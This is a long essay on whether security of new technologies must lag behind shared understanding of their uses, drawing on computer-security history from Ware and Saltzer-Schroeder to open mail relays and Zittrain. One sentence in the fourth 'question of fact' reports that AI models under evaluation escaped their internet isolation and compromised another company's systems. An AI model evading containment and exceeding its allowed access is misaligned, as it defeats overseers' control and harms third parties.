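# Whether the security of a new technology has to wait until people understand what it can do

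## What the claim says and what would make it true

Computer security means preventing uses of computers, and of the information in them, that the people in charge of them do not want. Engineers have often done this work late. Nadya Bliss, who heads a security research institute at Arizona State University, complained in ASU Now's *Security by design* that technologists usually put capability ahead of security and then patch weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting. Bliss wants designers to break this habit, but other people doubt that they can. The everyday form of their claim is that security is always an afterthought, and has to be, because nobody can protect a thing before people know what it can do.

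The World Wide Web is a useful example. In *Information Management*, Berners-Lee (1989) proposed the system to the managers of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and listed data security under "Non requirements". He reasoned that exchanging information mattered more at CERN than secrecy, and that the laboratory's computers could already protect any files that needed it. That was sensible for a laboratory, but banks and clinics later came to run on the same design. Someone who accepts the claim would say that nobody in 1989 could have written rules for online banking, though a sceptic would reply that passwords, access lists and encryption were already old by then.

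### The basic terms

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines security as the techniques that control who may use or modify a computer or the information in it. A violation happens when someone without authorization reads information, changes it, or stops a legitimate user from using it. "Unauthorized" means contrary to the wishes of whoever controls the information, so an act can't be a violation until that person has wishes about it.

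A **security policy** puts those wishes in writing by specifying which actions a system allows and who may take them. Bishop (2003) compared a university, which wants strangers to read its research, with a code-breaking agency, which may not want strangers to know that it breaks codes. A server that gives its files to anyone who requests them would satisfy the university's policy but violate the agency's, so whether the server is secure depends on the policy.

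A usable security policy has to be precise. In *Security Policies*, Anderson, Stajano and Lee mocked the kind of corporate policy that restricts data to people with a "need-to-know" but doesn't specify who decides what anyone needs to know. A precise policy can still be short. The Bell-LaPadula model of 1973, a response to US Air Force worries about secrets on shared mainframes, comes down to two rules: no program may read data above its own level of secrecy, and no program may write data to a lower level. The second rule is meant to stop a spy from planting a program that copies secret files to a place where the spy can read them.

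That picture of the spy is a simple **threat model**, the designer's account of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, which advises people who draft internet standards, Rescorla and Korver (2003) use a threat model to identify which threats matter and which are out of scope. Their model for the internet assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the connection between computers, including the power to forge messages, but has not compromised the computers themselves. A design that is secure under one threat model can be worthless under another, so a system can become insecure without any change to its code when different people start to use it or attack it.

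A **retrofit** adds protection to a system that is already in use. Bishop warned that features added this way often conflict with the existing design, and that the system then fails to meet its policy. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell who worked with Bliss, told ASU Now that retrofitting is "expensive and too disruptive". If retrofits were cheap and reliable, it would hardly matter whether security had to wait.

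The last two terms to define are design rules. **Default-deny** means forbidding everything that isn't expressly allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "fail-safe defaults" and argued for it because its mistakes are easier to notice. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user soon complains. But when the designer works from a list of forbidden actions, any action left off the list stays allowed, and ordinary use may never reveal the mistake. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the rule with a shop's emergency exit, which never lets outsiders in and lets insiders out only in an emergency. **Least privilege** means giving each program or user only the access its task needs. An airline's reservation agent, for example, can book and cancel seats but doesn't need to print the full passenger list, which the gate agent does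 need.

Saltzer and Schroeder observed that security is a negative requirement: to prove that a system meets it, one would have to show that the designers had anticipated every possible threat. Nobody can do that for any technology, new or old. To apply default-deny and least privilege, designers instead need to know what legitimate users need to do. A manager could probably write that down for an airline's booking desk in an afternoon, but people may not yet know it for an invention whose uses they are still discovering.

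### Three senses of "necessarily"

Suppose security does have to come late. The "have to" might be a matter of logic, of knowledge or of practice.

The claim is strictly false on the logical reading, which is that nobody can write a policy yet because the users, objects and actions it would have to mention have not taken shape. A policy that allows nothing is always available. Anderson and colleagues also treated drawing up a policy from scratch for a "completely new application" as a normal, if difficult, assignment. Believers presumably mean that nobody can yet write a policy that permits the useful actions and forbids the harmful ones, which is a point about knowledge. The logical reading still offers a useful caution, because if a system is insecure only relative to a policy, then people who call an early system insecure are often judging it by a policy that somebody wrote later, for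 other users.

The knowledge reading, which is the one worth arguing about, is that someone could write a policy but nobody knows enough to write a good one. Anderson and colleagues held that a designer needs to understand the setting and established working habits thoroughly, and should study past attacks on similar systems. A new technology has no established habits and few past attacks. The history of policy models seems to fit this reading. Bell-LaPadula applied to computers the rules governments already used for classified paper, and Clark-Wilson, a 1987 model for businesses, formalised double-entry bookkeeping. In both cases people had worked out the rules through long practice before anyone programmed them. But the same history can count against the claim, since the rules already existed and any designer who looked could have found them.

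Saltzer (1974) recalled that the builders of Multics, a multi-user operating system, articulated their protection principles, including default-deny, "only during the project rather than in advance". This supports the modest claim that designers learn what to protect by building, but not the stronger claim that they must wait until the public has used the product and been harmed by it.

On the practical reading, people know enough to secure a new technology, but no one will pay for the work or wait for it. In *Why Internet Security Is So Bad*, the security writer Schneier (2019) agreed with two essayists that internet security is terrible but does not affect people enough to become an issue. "Necessarily" is a strong word for this, because a liability law or one demanding customer could change the incentives, and the delay would then no longer be necessary.

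Real explanations tend to mix the readings. David Clark, one of the internet's early designers, told SC Magazine that public-key encryption did not exist yet, which is a gap in knowledge, and that the encryption boxes on sale were expensive, which is a practical obstacle. The distinction matters because ignorance calls for research, trials and hiring people to attack the system, while unwillingness to pay calls for a change in who bears the loss.

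### Whose understanding?

The claim also depends on who has to understand what the technology can do. A technology's capabilities include whatever people can make it do, intended or not, and knowledge of them spreads unevenly. Shared understanding here means that builders, buyers, users and lawmakers, not just experts, have a rough sense of what the technology can and cannot do.

Designers usually understand the machine, but they may know less about the people who will end up using it. Adamson (2007), in *The Technologist and Internet Security and Privacy Practices*, pointed out that for much of the 1970s and 1980s the internet's builders were also its main users, and that they made a network well suited to themselves. On that account, they understood very well how the technology worked for one population before a different population began to use it.

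Security specialists can have the opposite problem, knowing how attacks work but misjudging what will be at stake. Stephen Kent, an early internet security specialist, said in the Internet Hall of Fame's *Stephen Kent is Concerned about Your Internet Security* (2017) that he and his colleagues worried about governments intercepting messages but never imagined that the network would become key infrastructure.

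Attackers need much less understanding than either group, and they need nobody's agreement. *How Changing Technology Affects Security* (Schneier, 2012) gives the example of a bank robber who simply buys a car, while the police department has to decide that it needs one, find the budget, choose a model and train its officers. An attacker also needs to find only one of all the weaknesses a defender has to cover. If this pattern is general, security lags because defenders must act as a group, however well each of them understands the technology. Schneier allowed for exceptions such as fingerprinting, which helped the police at once and gave criminals nothing comparable.

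What buyers and users understand affects what they will pay for. In *What Would a More Secure Future Look Like?*, Clark (2008) thought that most internet users were already concerned about security and would be more so if they knew the true state of affairs. This is in some tension with Schneier's remark that bad security does not affect people enough. If Clark is right, buyers spend too little on security because they don't know how bad it is, and better information would help. But information alone will change little if Schneier is right, because buyers may have judged their own losses fairly well.

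Courts and lawmakers usually come last. To decide whether a manufacturer was careless, a court needs some idea of what a careful manufacturer would have foreseen. In *When Hacking Could Enable Murder*, Schneier predicted that the US Congress would act only after hacked machines had killed someone or shut down a city's emergency line, and that it would then act badly.

The meaning of the claim depends on who "people" are. If they are designers, a single memo in which an engineer foresaw the danger and described a remedy is serious evidence against the claim. The memo is irrelevant if "people" means lawmakers, and the claim is then nearly a truism, since legislatures seldom regulate what they have not heard of. Someone can switch between these meanings mid-argument without anybody noticing, but asking which protections need other people's consent makes the switch easier to catch. A designer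 can ship a product with default-deny switched on without asking anyone, whereas everyone on an encrypted network has to agree on a method, and a liability rule requires a legislature or a court.

### Three senses of "afterthought"

You can tell very little from an unprotected product about what its makers were thinking. They may never have considered security, may have put it off, or may have tried and failed to secure the product.

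Some dangers escape notice because the feature that creates them does not exist yet. Kent remembered a time when email was only text, so specialists had no malicious attachments to worry about. It can be hard to tell from documents of the time whether a danger had escaped notice. *Security issues are not discussed in this memo* (Denny, 2026) reproduces a mailing-list discussion in which Brian Carpenter, who worked on networks at CERN, recalled that the title sentence became a stock phrase in internet standards after 1992. Anyone who included it had at least remembered that security was a subject to consider.

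Postponing security is a different matter. In Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019), an engineer on ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, said the team considered its network a prototype and expected its mistakes to inform a later one. Berners-Lee's "Non requirements" is another example of postponement. Carpenter recalled that CERN saw elementary attacks over its networks from about 1986 and appointed its first network security person in about 1988, the year before the web proposal. People at the laboratory therefore knew that outsiders broke into computers, but this doesn't establish whether Berners-Lee had those attacks in mind or thought them relevant to a system for sharing documents.

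In other cases, people built protection that did not work. Rescorla and Korver noted that many wireless networks came with encryption so poor that it was "nearly useless". Saltzer and Schroeder reported that testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems and had succeeded every time, and that even systems built with security as a major aim had flaws that let people bypass the controls.

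If the knowledge reading is right, we would expect to find dangers that nobody considered. Postponement seems to fit the practical reading better, unless the designers put the work off because they expected to know more later. Failed attempts are hard for both sides to explain, because the makers plainly did not think they had to wait, yet starting early did not get them a secure system.

### Four questions of fact

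Definitions cannot settle the rest. The dispute turns on four matters that evidence can bear on.

1. **Did people know of the dangers in time?** "In time" means before so many people depended on the design that changing it became very costly. A vague warning that computers need protection counts for little. A warning that described the eventual attack, and reached someone with the power to alter the design, counts for a great deal.
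2. **Did anyone know of workable remedies in time?** A remedy on paper is not enough if the machines of the day could not run it or no customer could afford it.
3. **What happened when builders put security first?** If they produced systems that resisted attack and that people wanted, security did not have to wait. If the systems were sound and nobody bought them, the practical reading gains. If attackers got in by routes that no one had imagined, the knowledge reading does.
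4. **Does the answer change when even the makers do not know the technology's limits?** The designers of a booking system can list what it does. The makers of AI agents, which are language models connected to tools with which they can act, are less well placed. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, noted that in July 2026, by OpenAI's own account, models under evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of another company's systems.

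## The view that security must wait for shared understanding

People who believe that security has to come late seldom explain why, and no single text contains the whole argument. The version below is reconstructed from the work of several writers, most of whom had other purposes.

1. A system is secure or insecure only relative to a security policy.
2. A policy has to sort the things people can do with the system into proper and improper.
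3. People can sort actions this way only if they share expectations about what the technology is for.
4. With a new technology, those expectations form through use.
5. So protection designed before the technology is in wide use will guard against the wrong things, or will forbid uses that would have proved valuable.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from the usual definitions in computer security. Kerr (2016), a law professor, argued for something close to step 3 in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, but only about access to other people's computers. Kerr added that expectations about such access were unsettled because the internet was young, which is much of step 4. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, made the related argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people cannot know a new technology's harmful consequences well enough to act on them until it has spread. However,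 Collingridge was writing about consequences, and people can know what a technology does without agreeing on what it is for.

The internet scholar Jonathan Zittrain partly defends step 5. Zittrain (2008), in *Battle of the Networks*, described telephone and computer networks whose owners had to approve every new use, and found that few new uses appeared. The mathematician John von Neumann was pessimistic about foresight more generally. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes a 1955 essay in which von Neumann said that most "first guesses" about the changes technology was bringing were wrong, and that nobody could reasonably ask for a complete recipe in advance.

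None of these writers concluded that anyone should wait. Kerr wanted judges to choose rules immediately, Collingridge wanted technologies that are easy to alter, and von Neumann recommended "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Zittrain thought the open internet could not go on as it was. The advice to wait follows from step 5 only if we also assume that faulty early protection does more harm than none, or that nobody can repair it later. People who use the argument rarely state this assumption, although it is the weakest part.

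### What counts as an intrusion

Kerr started from ordinary trespass. New York's statute forbids entering premises "unlawfully", which it defines as entering without being "licensed or privileged" to do so, but the definition doesn't make clear when that is. People still know rules that they could not work out from the statute alone. They know that on a weekday afternoon they may try the unlocked door of a flower shop but not the unlocked door of a house, that an open shop window is not an invitation to climb in, and that finding a lost key does not entitle them to use it.

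American computer-crime laws forbid "unauthorized" access in equally bare terms, but legislators passed them before people had comparable habits to rely on. "No one knows what it means to 'access' a computer," Kerr (2003) complained in *Cybercrime's Scope*. The prosecution of Auernheimer, whom Kerr represented on appeal, illustrates the problem. Auernheimer had used a program to collect information that AT&T had posted on its website at addresses it thought nobody would guess. The government compared the site to a home with its front door left unlocked, while the defence argued that putting information on a website makes it available to everyone. The appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district, so it never decided which side was right about access.

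Kerr also drew on a survey in which Matthew Kugler asked 593 American adults about the facts of several such cases. Respondents rated how far each person had been authorized to use the computer, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). They gave an employee who checked the weather on a work computer an average of only 2.32, yet 60 percent wanted no punishment for it and another 32 percent nothing worse than a parking ticket. Kerr inferred that lay opinions about the word "authorized" are a poor guide to norms of trespass. The same figures could also count against step 4, because respondents may already have had the expectations and lacked only a word that fitted them. They agreed fairly well about what to excuse, and 77 percent wanted to treat an employee who sold trade secrets as a serious criminal.

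Old expectations can also carry over to new machines. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the internet by exploiting software flaws and guessing passwords. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, reasoning that he had not used the flawed programs for anything like their intended function and had no authority to enter the accounts whose passwords were guessed. Kerr held the decision up as a model and compared guessing a password to picking a lock. Kerr also thought everyone agrees on the easy cases, such as that reading a stranger's email with a guessed password invades privacy and that visiting a public web page does not. Norms still have to form for the cases in between, such as shared passwords and unread terms of use, but this gap is much smaller than step 4 implies.

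Kerr's proposal for the disputed cases causes more difficulty for step 3. He would count access to a website as unauthorized only when someone gets past a check on who they are, such as a password. Hidden addresses and blocks on particular machines are "speed bumps" that anyone may bypass. An owner who wants to keep people out can then add a password gate without waiting for the public to decide what websites are for. Users need to share only the expectation that the gate means "keep out", which will also cover uses nobody has thought of yet. About a decade earlier, Kerr had proposed a test based on "code-based restrictions", which he came to think too vague. His first rule needed correcting, as von Neumann would have predicted, but having proposed it did not stop him from correcting it.

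### How a courtesy became a fault

Email is a case where expectations reversed while the machines' behaviour stayed the same. An open relay is a mail server that forwards messages from anyone to anyone, even if neither person has any connection with the server's owner. Free Software Magazine's *The history and future of SMTP* explains that administrators once ran open relays on purpose because connections were slow and unreliable, and the network was small enough for its members to recognise one another. Relaying other people's mail gave each message a better chance of arriving, and a server's owner could expect the same help in return.

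Later, senders of bulk advertising discovered that they could use a stranger's server to deliver their mail and hide who had sent it. Lindberg (1999), in *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs*, recommended how mail software should respond. The document is RFC 2505, part of the Requests for Comments series in which internet engineers publish standards and advice. Lindberg called unauthorized relaying theft of the relay's resources. Bulk mail was a considerable burden on mail providers at the time. One modest advertisement sent to 10,000 customers of the same provider took up 100 megabytes, when a state-of-the-art disk held only 4 gigabytes.

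Lindberg suggested that a server accept a message if it is addressed to a domain the server handles or sent by a machine on the owner's list of authorized machines, and refuse all other messages. This is default-deny, whereas the older custom was to accept those other messages too.

Other people enforced the new norm. According to Spamhaus, which tracks spam, several groups published lists of open relays so that other servers could refuse their mail, and the developers of mail software changed its default settings so that new installations would not relay mail for strangers. Indiana University's *In Unix, what is an open mail relay?* attributes open relays to misconfigured or outdated software and tells anyone who runs one that it is "essential to fix the problem right away".

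The case of open mail relays supports the early steps of the argument. A server that forwarded strangers' mail came to be considered defective because policy changed, not because its code did. If an engineer had closed every relay at the start, messages would have been lost, along with a service the owners wanted. Even in 1999, administrators needed some knowledge of how people legitimately used mail before they closed a relay. Lindberg warned that closing one could block correctly addressed mail, especially mail passing through gateways to systems with different address formats, and advised administrators to make a careful inventory first.

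By the time administrators agreed, their agreement did less to reduce spam. The Internet Mail Consortium tested large samples of mail servers between 1998 and 2002. Its *Allowing Relaying in SMTP* reports that in the 18 months to August 2002, the share that relayed mail for strangers fell from over 6 percent to under 1 percent, while the amount of spam reaching a typical user rose significantly. The consortium concluded that the two were unrelated. That is too strong, since spam might have grown even faster if the relays had stayed open. But Lindberg had already warned that if 99 percent of servers refused to relay, spammers would find the remaining 1 percent or connect to each recipient directly.

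### What Postel wrote in 1975

The problem of unwanted messages was known before the 1990s. *On the Junk Mail Problem* (Postel, 1975), the one-page RFC 706, pointed out that a computer on ARPANET could not selectively refuse messages. It had to read everything addressed to it, so a single malfunctioning machine could waste the computer's processor time and slow the network for everyone. Postel wanted a computer to be able to tell the IMP, the device that connected it to the network, to block messages from a named source. The receiving IMP could keep the list of blocked sources, or it could pass the request to the IMP nearest the sender, which would spare the network the traffic. A computer might count the unwanted messages from each source and request a block once the rate passed a threshold.

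The memo is weaker evidence than its title suggests. Postel was concerned with machines that were faulty, misbehaving or "simply annoying", and did not mention advertising or relays. The messages he discussed were units of traffic between computers, and email was only one kind. CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, credits Postel with predicting local blocklists and limits on sending rates. That is a fair description of the memo's remedy, but it would be generous to say he forecast the spam trade. Postel was not alone in raising such problems. Word to the Wise's *Email History through RFCs* (2014) cites a mention of electronic junk mail in an RFC of October 1973 and a discussion of how to verify a message's sender in another of July 1974. According to Free Software Magazine, a sales representative of the computer maker DEC became an early spammer in 1978 by sending an actual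 advertisement.

Postel's proposal matters more for its form than for its foresight, because it did not require the owners of two computers to agree on what junk was. Each owner could refuse whatever they found annoying, and change that decision later by sending another command. Much protection comes from letting each owner set a policy separately, whereas step 3 treats a policy as something a whole community must settle. The blocklists of the relay years worked in much the same way, although many owners relied on somebody else's list.

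Open relays undermined this remedy. Refusing mail by its source works only if the source is responsible for the spam, and relayed spam arrives from an innocent server. Lindberg complained that unauthorized relaying made it impossible to block spam without also blocking legitimate mail. Long before anyone was selling anything by email, a designer of mail systems could have asked how recipients would refuse unwanted mail if every server forwarded mail for everyone.

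A designer who asked that question would not have had to close the relays. Lindberg's first requirement is that mail software must "be able to" restrict relaying. Programmers could have built in that ability while relaying was still a courtesy, and left it switched off. The need for a switch was much easier to foresee than the right setting, which depended on how people used email and did change.

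### The uses that early rules shut out

Step 5 predicts two kinds of failure, guarding against the wrong things and shutting out good uses. Default-deny removes most of the risk of the first, but it still shuts out good uses, because a list of permitted actions can include only those somebody has already thought of.

Zittrain's history of the American telephone illustrates how restricting a technology can hold back invention. AT&T owned the telephones as well as the lines and did not let customers attach anything to them. It forbade the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic funnel invented in 1921 that fitted over the mouthpiece and kept people nearby from overhearing a call. In 1955 the Federal Communications Commission agreed that AT&T could block the device, but a court overruled the commission. Tom Carter then fought AT&T over the Carterfone of 1959, which connected two-way radios to the telephone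 network. The commission sided with Carter, ruling that AT&T could not block a device that did not harm the network. Outside inventors then introduced the answering machine, the fax machine and the modem, which first connected home computers to other computers.

CompuServe, an online service of the 1980s, also required outsiders to get approval before they could offer anything new. It grew from 100,000 subscribers to almost two million between 1984 and 1994, but its main functions hardly changed. Zittrain speculated that the managers of such services may have believed all the important functions already existed: news, weather, bulletin boards, chat, email and a little shopping. Comparing CompuServe with the internet doesn't isolate the effect of approval rules, because the internet also had government subsidies and flat-rate pricing, while CompuServe charged by the minute. The telephone case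 is better evidence because the rule changed while the network stayed the same.

These cases show a limit in the standard defence of default-deny. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured the rule because its mistakes are noticed when a legitimate user complains. An airline clerk who cannot cancel a booking will complain, but users cannot report that they have been denied a service nobody has invented yet. Carter could petition only because he had already built his device and sold it, against AT&T's wishes.

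In return, the closed networks gained security. Zittrain (2008), in *Cybersecurity and the Generative Dilemma*, called them "secure and sterile". Hackers had found that a toy whistle from a cereal box could produce the 2,600-hertz tone that signaled to AT&T's equipment that a line was idle, and they used it to make free calls. AT&T responded by moving its control signals out of the channel that carried customers' voices. CompuServe likewise kept subscribers' data apart from programs, so Morris's worm could not have spread there as it did on the internet. Zittrain considered installing software sent from a distance essential to the way people use the internet, and the same separation would have prevented it.

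Zittrain named the attitude behind the internet's openness the **procrastination principle**. It is the assumption that most of a network's problems "can be solved later or by others", so the network itself should do nothing its users can take care of. Zittrain traced it to a 1984 paper in which Clark, Saltzer and David Reed argued that most features belong in the computers at the edges of a network rather than in the middle. Their argument is about where to put a feature, though, and someone could follow it while building strong protection into the edge computers from the first day. Zittrain added the idea of leaving problems for later. The principle came with a second assumption, that other people on the network would be competent and well-meaning, and he saw both assumptions in the internet's lack of any built-in way to identify its users. He saw the same principle in operating systems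 such as Windows and Unix, which their makers left incomplete so that other people could add to them.

This principle does not fit well with the claim that security must wait for understanding. Zittrain admitted that a design devoted to simplicity may leave out the solution to "certain foreseeable problems", and called the choice a risky bet with a high payoff. Someone who makes such a bet may understand the danger and judge that openness matters more. Zittrain also did not want the bet to run forever. Van Schewick (2010) noted in *Do we need a new generativity principle?* that Zittrain proposed a replacement principle meant to address the internet's security problem and prevent a widespread lockdown of personal computers. In a reply to critics in Boston Review, Zittrain maintained that the best solutions do not assume a zero-sum trade-off between security and "generativity", his word for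 a system's openness to new uses from anyone.

The Carterfone ruling is a solution of that sort. The commission knew it wanted to protect the telephone network, so it prohibited harm to the network and allowed everything else. It did not need to foresee the modem. The choice in Step 5 is between protecting the wrong thing and forbidding the good uses, and the ruling mostly avoided both, though it left out some harms. In 1984 a hobbyist named Tom Jennings wrote FIDOnet, a program that let home computers telephone one another at night to exchange messages. When its directory contained a wrong number, a computer would call a stranger every two minutes at four in the morning. The rule did not cover these calls because they did not harm the network.

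### Waiting, or keeping designs easy to change

People who favour waiting sometimes appeal to Collingridge's point that knowledge comes late, which is half of what he called the "dilemma of control". Genus and Stirling (2018) quote his summary in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, when people can still change a technology, they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates this as a tension between the conditions for adequate knowledge and those for adequate control.

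Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time those effects were obvious, change was difficult. Collingridge argued that change becomes difficult because technologies grow to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many more.

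The Collingridge dilemma supports the claim that early knowledge is poor, but it doesn't support waiting, because by the time people understand a technology, it is expensive to change. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) presents the dilemma mainly as a point about the difficulty of late control. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake "quickly and cheaply" and undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling complained that many who cite the dilemma neglect his remedies. Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open, choosing options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost, and preferring many small units to a few large ones.

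Lindberg's advice on spam is an example of this in software. He assumed that spammers would find ways around any rules, so he recommended two measures that don't depend on knowing what the next kind of spam will be. The first is to keep the patterns that identify unwanted mail in a separate file, which an administrator can edit without replacing the program. The second is that a server refusing a message should usually report a temporary error instead of a permanent one. The sending server then holds the message and tries again, which gives the administrator time to notice a mistaken rule before legitimate mail bounces.

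Croy raised a good objection to Collingridge. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and to decide how much to spend, a designer has to predict how frequent and how serious the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had declared impossible. Nobody in 1908 could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring air pollution they did not expect. Croy replied that for most technologies, people are never so ignorant. The consequences of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Where knowledge really is scarce, developers can pursue several designs at once and make sure that some are easy to correct.

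For computers, the force of Croy's objection depends on who has to make the correction. An editable file of rules on one mail server is an easy precaution, and its owner hardly needs a forecast to justify it. A change that thousands of independent owners must adopt together is much harder, and Zittrain's account of the Morris worm suggests that this difficulty can arise early. The internet of 1988 had about sixty thousand computers, and the worm got into an estimated 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Their owners answered to no common authority, and Zittrain found no sign in the records that anyone afterwards considered changing the network's basic design, since the cost would have been far out of proportion to the threat as people then saw it. Few of those machines were personal computers, the web did not yet exist, and most of the buyers, users and lawmakers whose shared understanding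 designers were supposedly waiting for had never been online.

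## The view that early insecurity was avoidable

The opposing view is that builders could have secured early computers and networks much better with knowledge they already had. Its central argument is that designers can limit what each part of a system can access without predicting what people will try to do with the system. For example, a bank manager can decide not to give the cleaners a key to the vault without foreseeing every kind of theft.

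Users and their programs act on files, devices, connections and other programs. A program can leak or damage a file only if it can reach that file. If the designer lists what each program may reach and the machine enforces the list, this limits the harm a program can do, even by tricks that nobody has thought of. The designer needs to know what the machine contains, which is much easier to find out than what people will eventually use it for.

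Listing what a program may access limits the damage it can do only if the list is short, so the list gives little protection when a program needs access to nearly everything. The list also doesn't stop a program from misusing what it is allowed to access. The mail servers that forwarded spam for strangers stayed within their permissions, because their owners had set them up to forward strangers' mail.

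### Ware's warnings

Early computers mostly ran one job at a time, so operators could protect secrets by clearing the machine between jobs. In the 1960s computers began to serve many users at once, and strangers' programs shared the same memory. Willis Ware worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967), he told a conference to expect deliberate attempts to break into these shared machines, whether they held military secrets or company files.

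Ware went through a diagram of a typical shared computer part by part, looking for ways that information could escape. A faulty circuit might let one program read another's memory. An operator might swap the control program for a doctored one, a maintenance engineer might rewire the machine to bypass its protections, and an outsider might tap the lines to distant terminals. He called for protections including hardware that confines each program to its own area of memory and a set of powerful instructions that only the control program may use. In a companion paper, *System Implications of Information Privacy*, Petersen and Turn (1967) proposed passwords that work only once. They thought engineers could build systems in which the cost of protection was proportional to how much of it an owner wanted.

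Ware did not need to know what people would use the computers for, because a payroll program and a missile program run on the same parts. He found policy harder. The armed forces already had grades of secrecy, clearances and penalties, but for private information there was "not even a commonly accepted set of categories". He also doubted that designers of commercial systems could count on users' good will. According to Zittrain, the internet's designers later did count on it.

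The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) came from a task force that Ware chaired for the US Department of Defense. The task force recommended giving each part of the control program "only as much freedom of the machine as it needs", which is essentially least privilege. It also wanted the hardware to respond in a known way to every possible instruction, including those its makers had never defined, because an attacker might find an undefined one that bypassed the controls. A designer can meet that requirement without guessing which instruction an attacker would try. The task force expected security to cost least if designers considered it before they settled the hardware and software.

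Its members thought existing technology could protect a closed system, where every user has a security clearance and every terminal sits in a guarded room, but not an open one, with uncleared users on unprotected lines. They wrote that designers were "still on the steep part of the learning curve". Defense Department rules then prohibited operating shared computers, and the task force wanted the rules relaxed so that people could gain experience. So even the people giving these early warnings expected to learn by using the technology, although they meant to start with cleared users.

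The Defense Department classified the report as confidential but conceded in a note on the cover that computer experts already knew everything in it. When RAND put the report online, Ware (2000) recalled that it had stayed classified for nine years, although it circulated widely. In a separate RAND paper, *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls*, Ware (1970) urged people to formulate safeguards before collections of personal data "proliferate widely and without control". Specialists therefore knew a good deal by 1970, but this was far from a shared understanding.

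### The reference monitor and the case against patching

James Anderson, a consultant who had served on Ware's task force, then wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force. (He is not the Anderson who mocked corporate security policies.) The study concentrated on the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to attack the system from inside. Anderson complained that the designers of commercial systems had "never considered other than a benign environment" and had built controls only to contain accidents.

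Anderson's remedy was the **reference monitor**, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, device or other program. It works from a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell lists the permitted actions, such as reading or writing. When a program tries to open a file, the monitor looks up the cell for that program and file, and blocks the attempt unless the cell allows it. Anderson required that nobody could tamper with the monitor, that no program could get around it, and that it was small enough to test completely.

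He used a Honeywell system of the time to show how designs fell short. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that restriction while most of the operating system was running. Programs had to call on the operating system to read input or write output, so an attacker who could mislead it could reach anything. In effect, the whole operating system had become part of the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big for anyone to verify.

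For the same reason, Anderson called it "futile" to secure such systems by patching known faults. He described a large system that its owners and manufacturer had repaired after a team of testers broke in. They made more than 250 changes over 10 to 15 person-years, but a second attempt to break in succeeded in less than one person-week. Anderson's panel estimated that around $500,000 of repairs would raise the cost of breaking into a typical system from about $3,000 to about $8,000, and that only a complete redesign, at $10 million or more, would keep the attacker out. The break-in is good evidence, though it is a single case. The cost figures are weaker, because they are estimates from people who were asking the Air Force to pay for a new design.

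Anderson also acknowledged gaps in the monitor. It depends on other measures to identify users, guard the building and protect the lines, and it assumes that the hardware works. In his second volume, Anderson added that designers should begin with a formal model that includes the system's intended use, and that different uses would need different models. This partly supports the view that security has to wait. Engineers can build the checking mechanism before anyone knows the uses, but somebody still has to fill in the table. The Air Force could fill it in from its existing clearances, while a company with a new kind of product may have no existing rules to draw on.

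### Three principles and a new device

Saltzer, another member of Ware's task force, gave the most general version of this advice. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), in 1974 he published five principles drawn from his work on Multics, and he expanded them with Schroeder the next year. Their list had eight principles, which they offered because nobody had a complete method for keeping flaws out of a large system. Wagner, in *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, reduces most of them to a line each, and the table below does much the same.

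| Principle | What it asks of the designer |
|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small and simple enough to inspect line by line |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless someone has granted it (default-deny) |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object |
| Open design | Don't rely on keeping the design secret |
| Separation of privilege | Require two parties to agree before a dangerous act, such as launching a missile |
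| Least privilege | Give each program and user only what the task needs |
| Least common mechanism | Have users share as few parts of the system as possible |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy enough that people use it correctly |

A hypothetical device can show how far such rules go without knowledge of uses. It is a small box with a microphone, a loudspeaker, some storage and an internet connection. Its maker invites other companies to write programs for it and does not know what those programs will do.

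Under default-deny, a newly installed program can use none of the four parts until the owner allows it. Under least privilege, a program that plays the sound of rain can use only the loudspeaker. A criminal who takes over that program can play sounds in somebody's bedroom but can't listen in. Under complete mediation, the box checks permission each time a program turns on the microphone, not just when the owner installs the program, so an owner who withdraws permission at bedtime can be sure that the recording has stopped. The maker could write all of these rules before the first outside program existed, because they refer only to the parts of the box.

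The rules leave several questions unanswered. A program that listens for breaking glass and alerts the owner needs the microphone and the internet connection, but so does a program that spies on the household, so a list of the parts each one uses can't tell them apart. The maker might offer a narrower permission that tells a program only how loud the room is, but would first need some idea of what honest programs will require. It isn't clear who counts as the owner in a rented flat, or what protections guests are owed. The loudspeaker may also be less harmless than it looks, since a program could use it to speak commands to a voice-controlled device across the room. An inventory of the box wouldn't reveal that danger, because it depends on what else is in the room.

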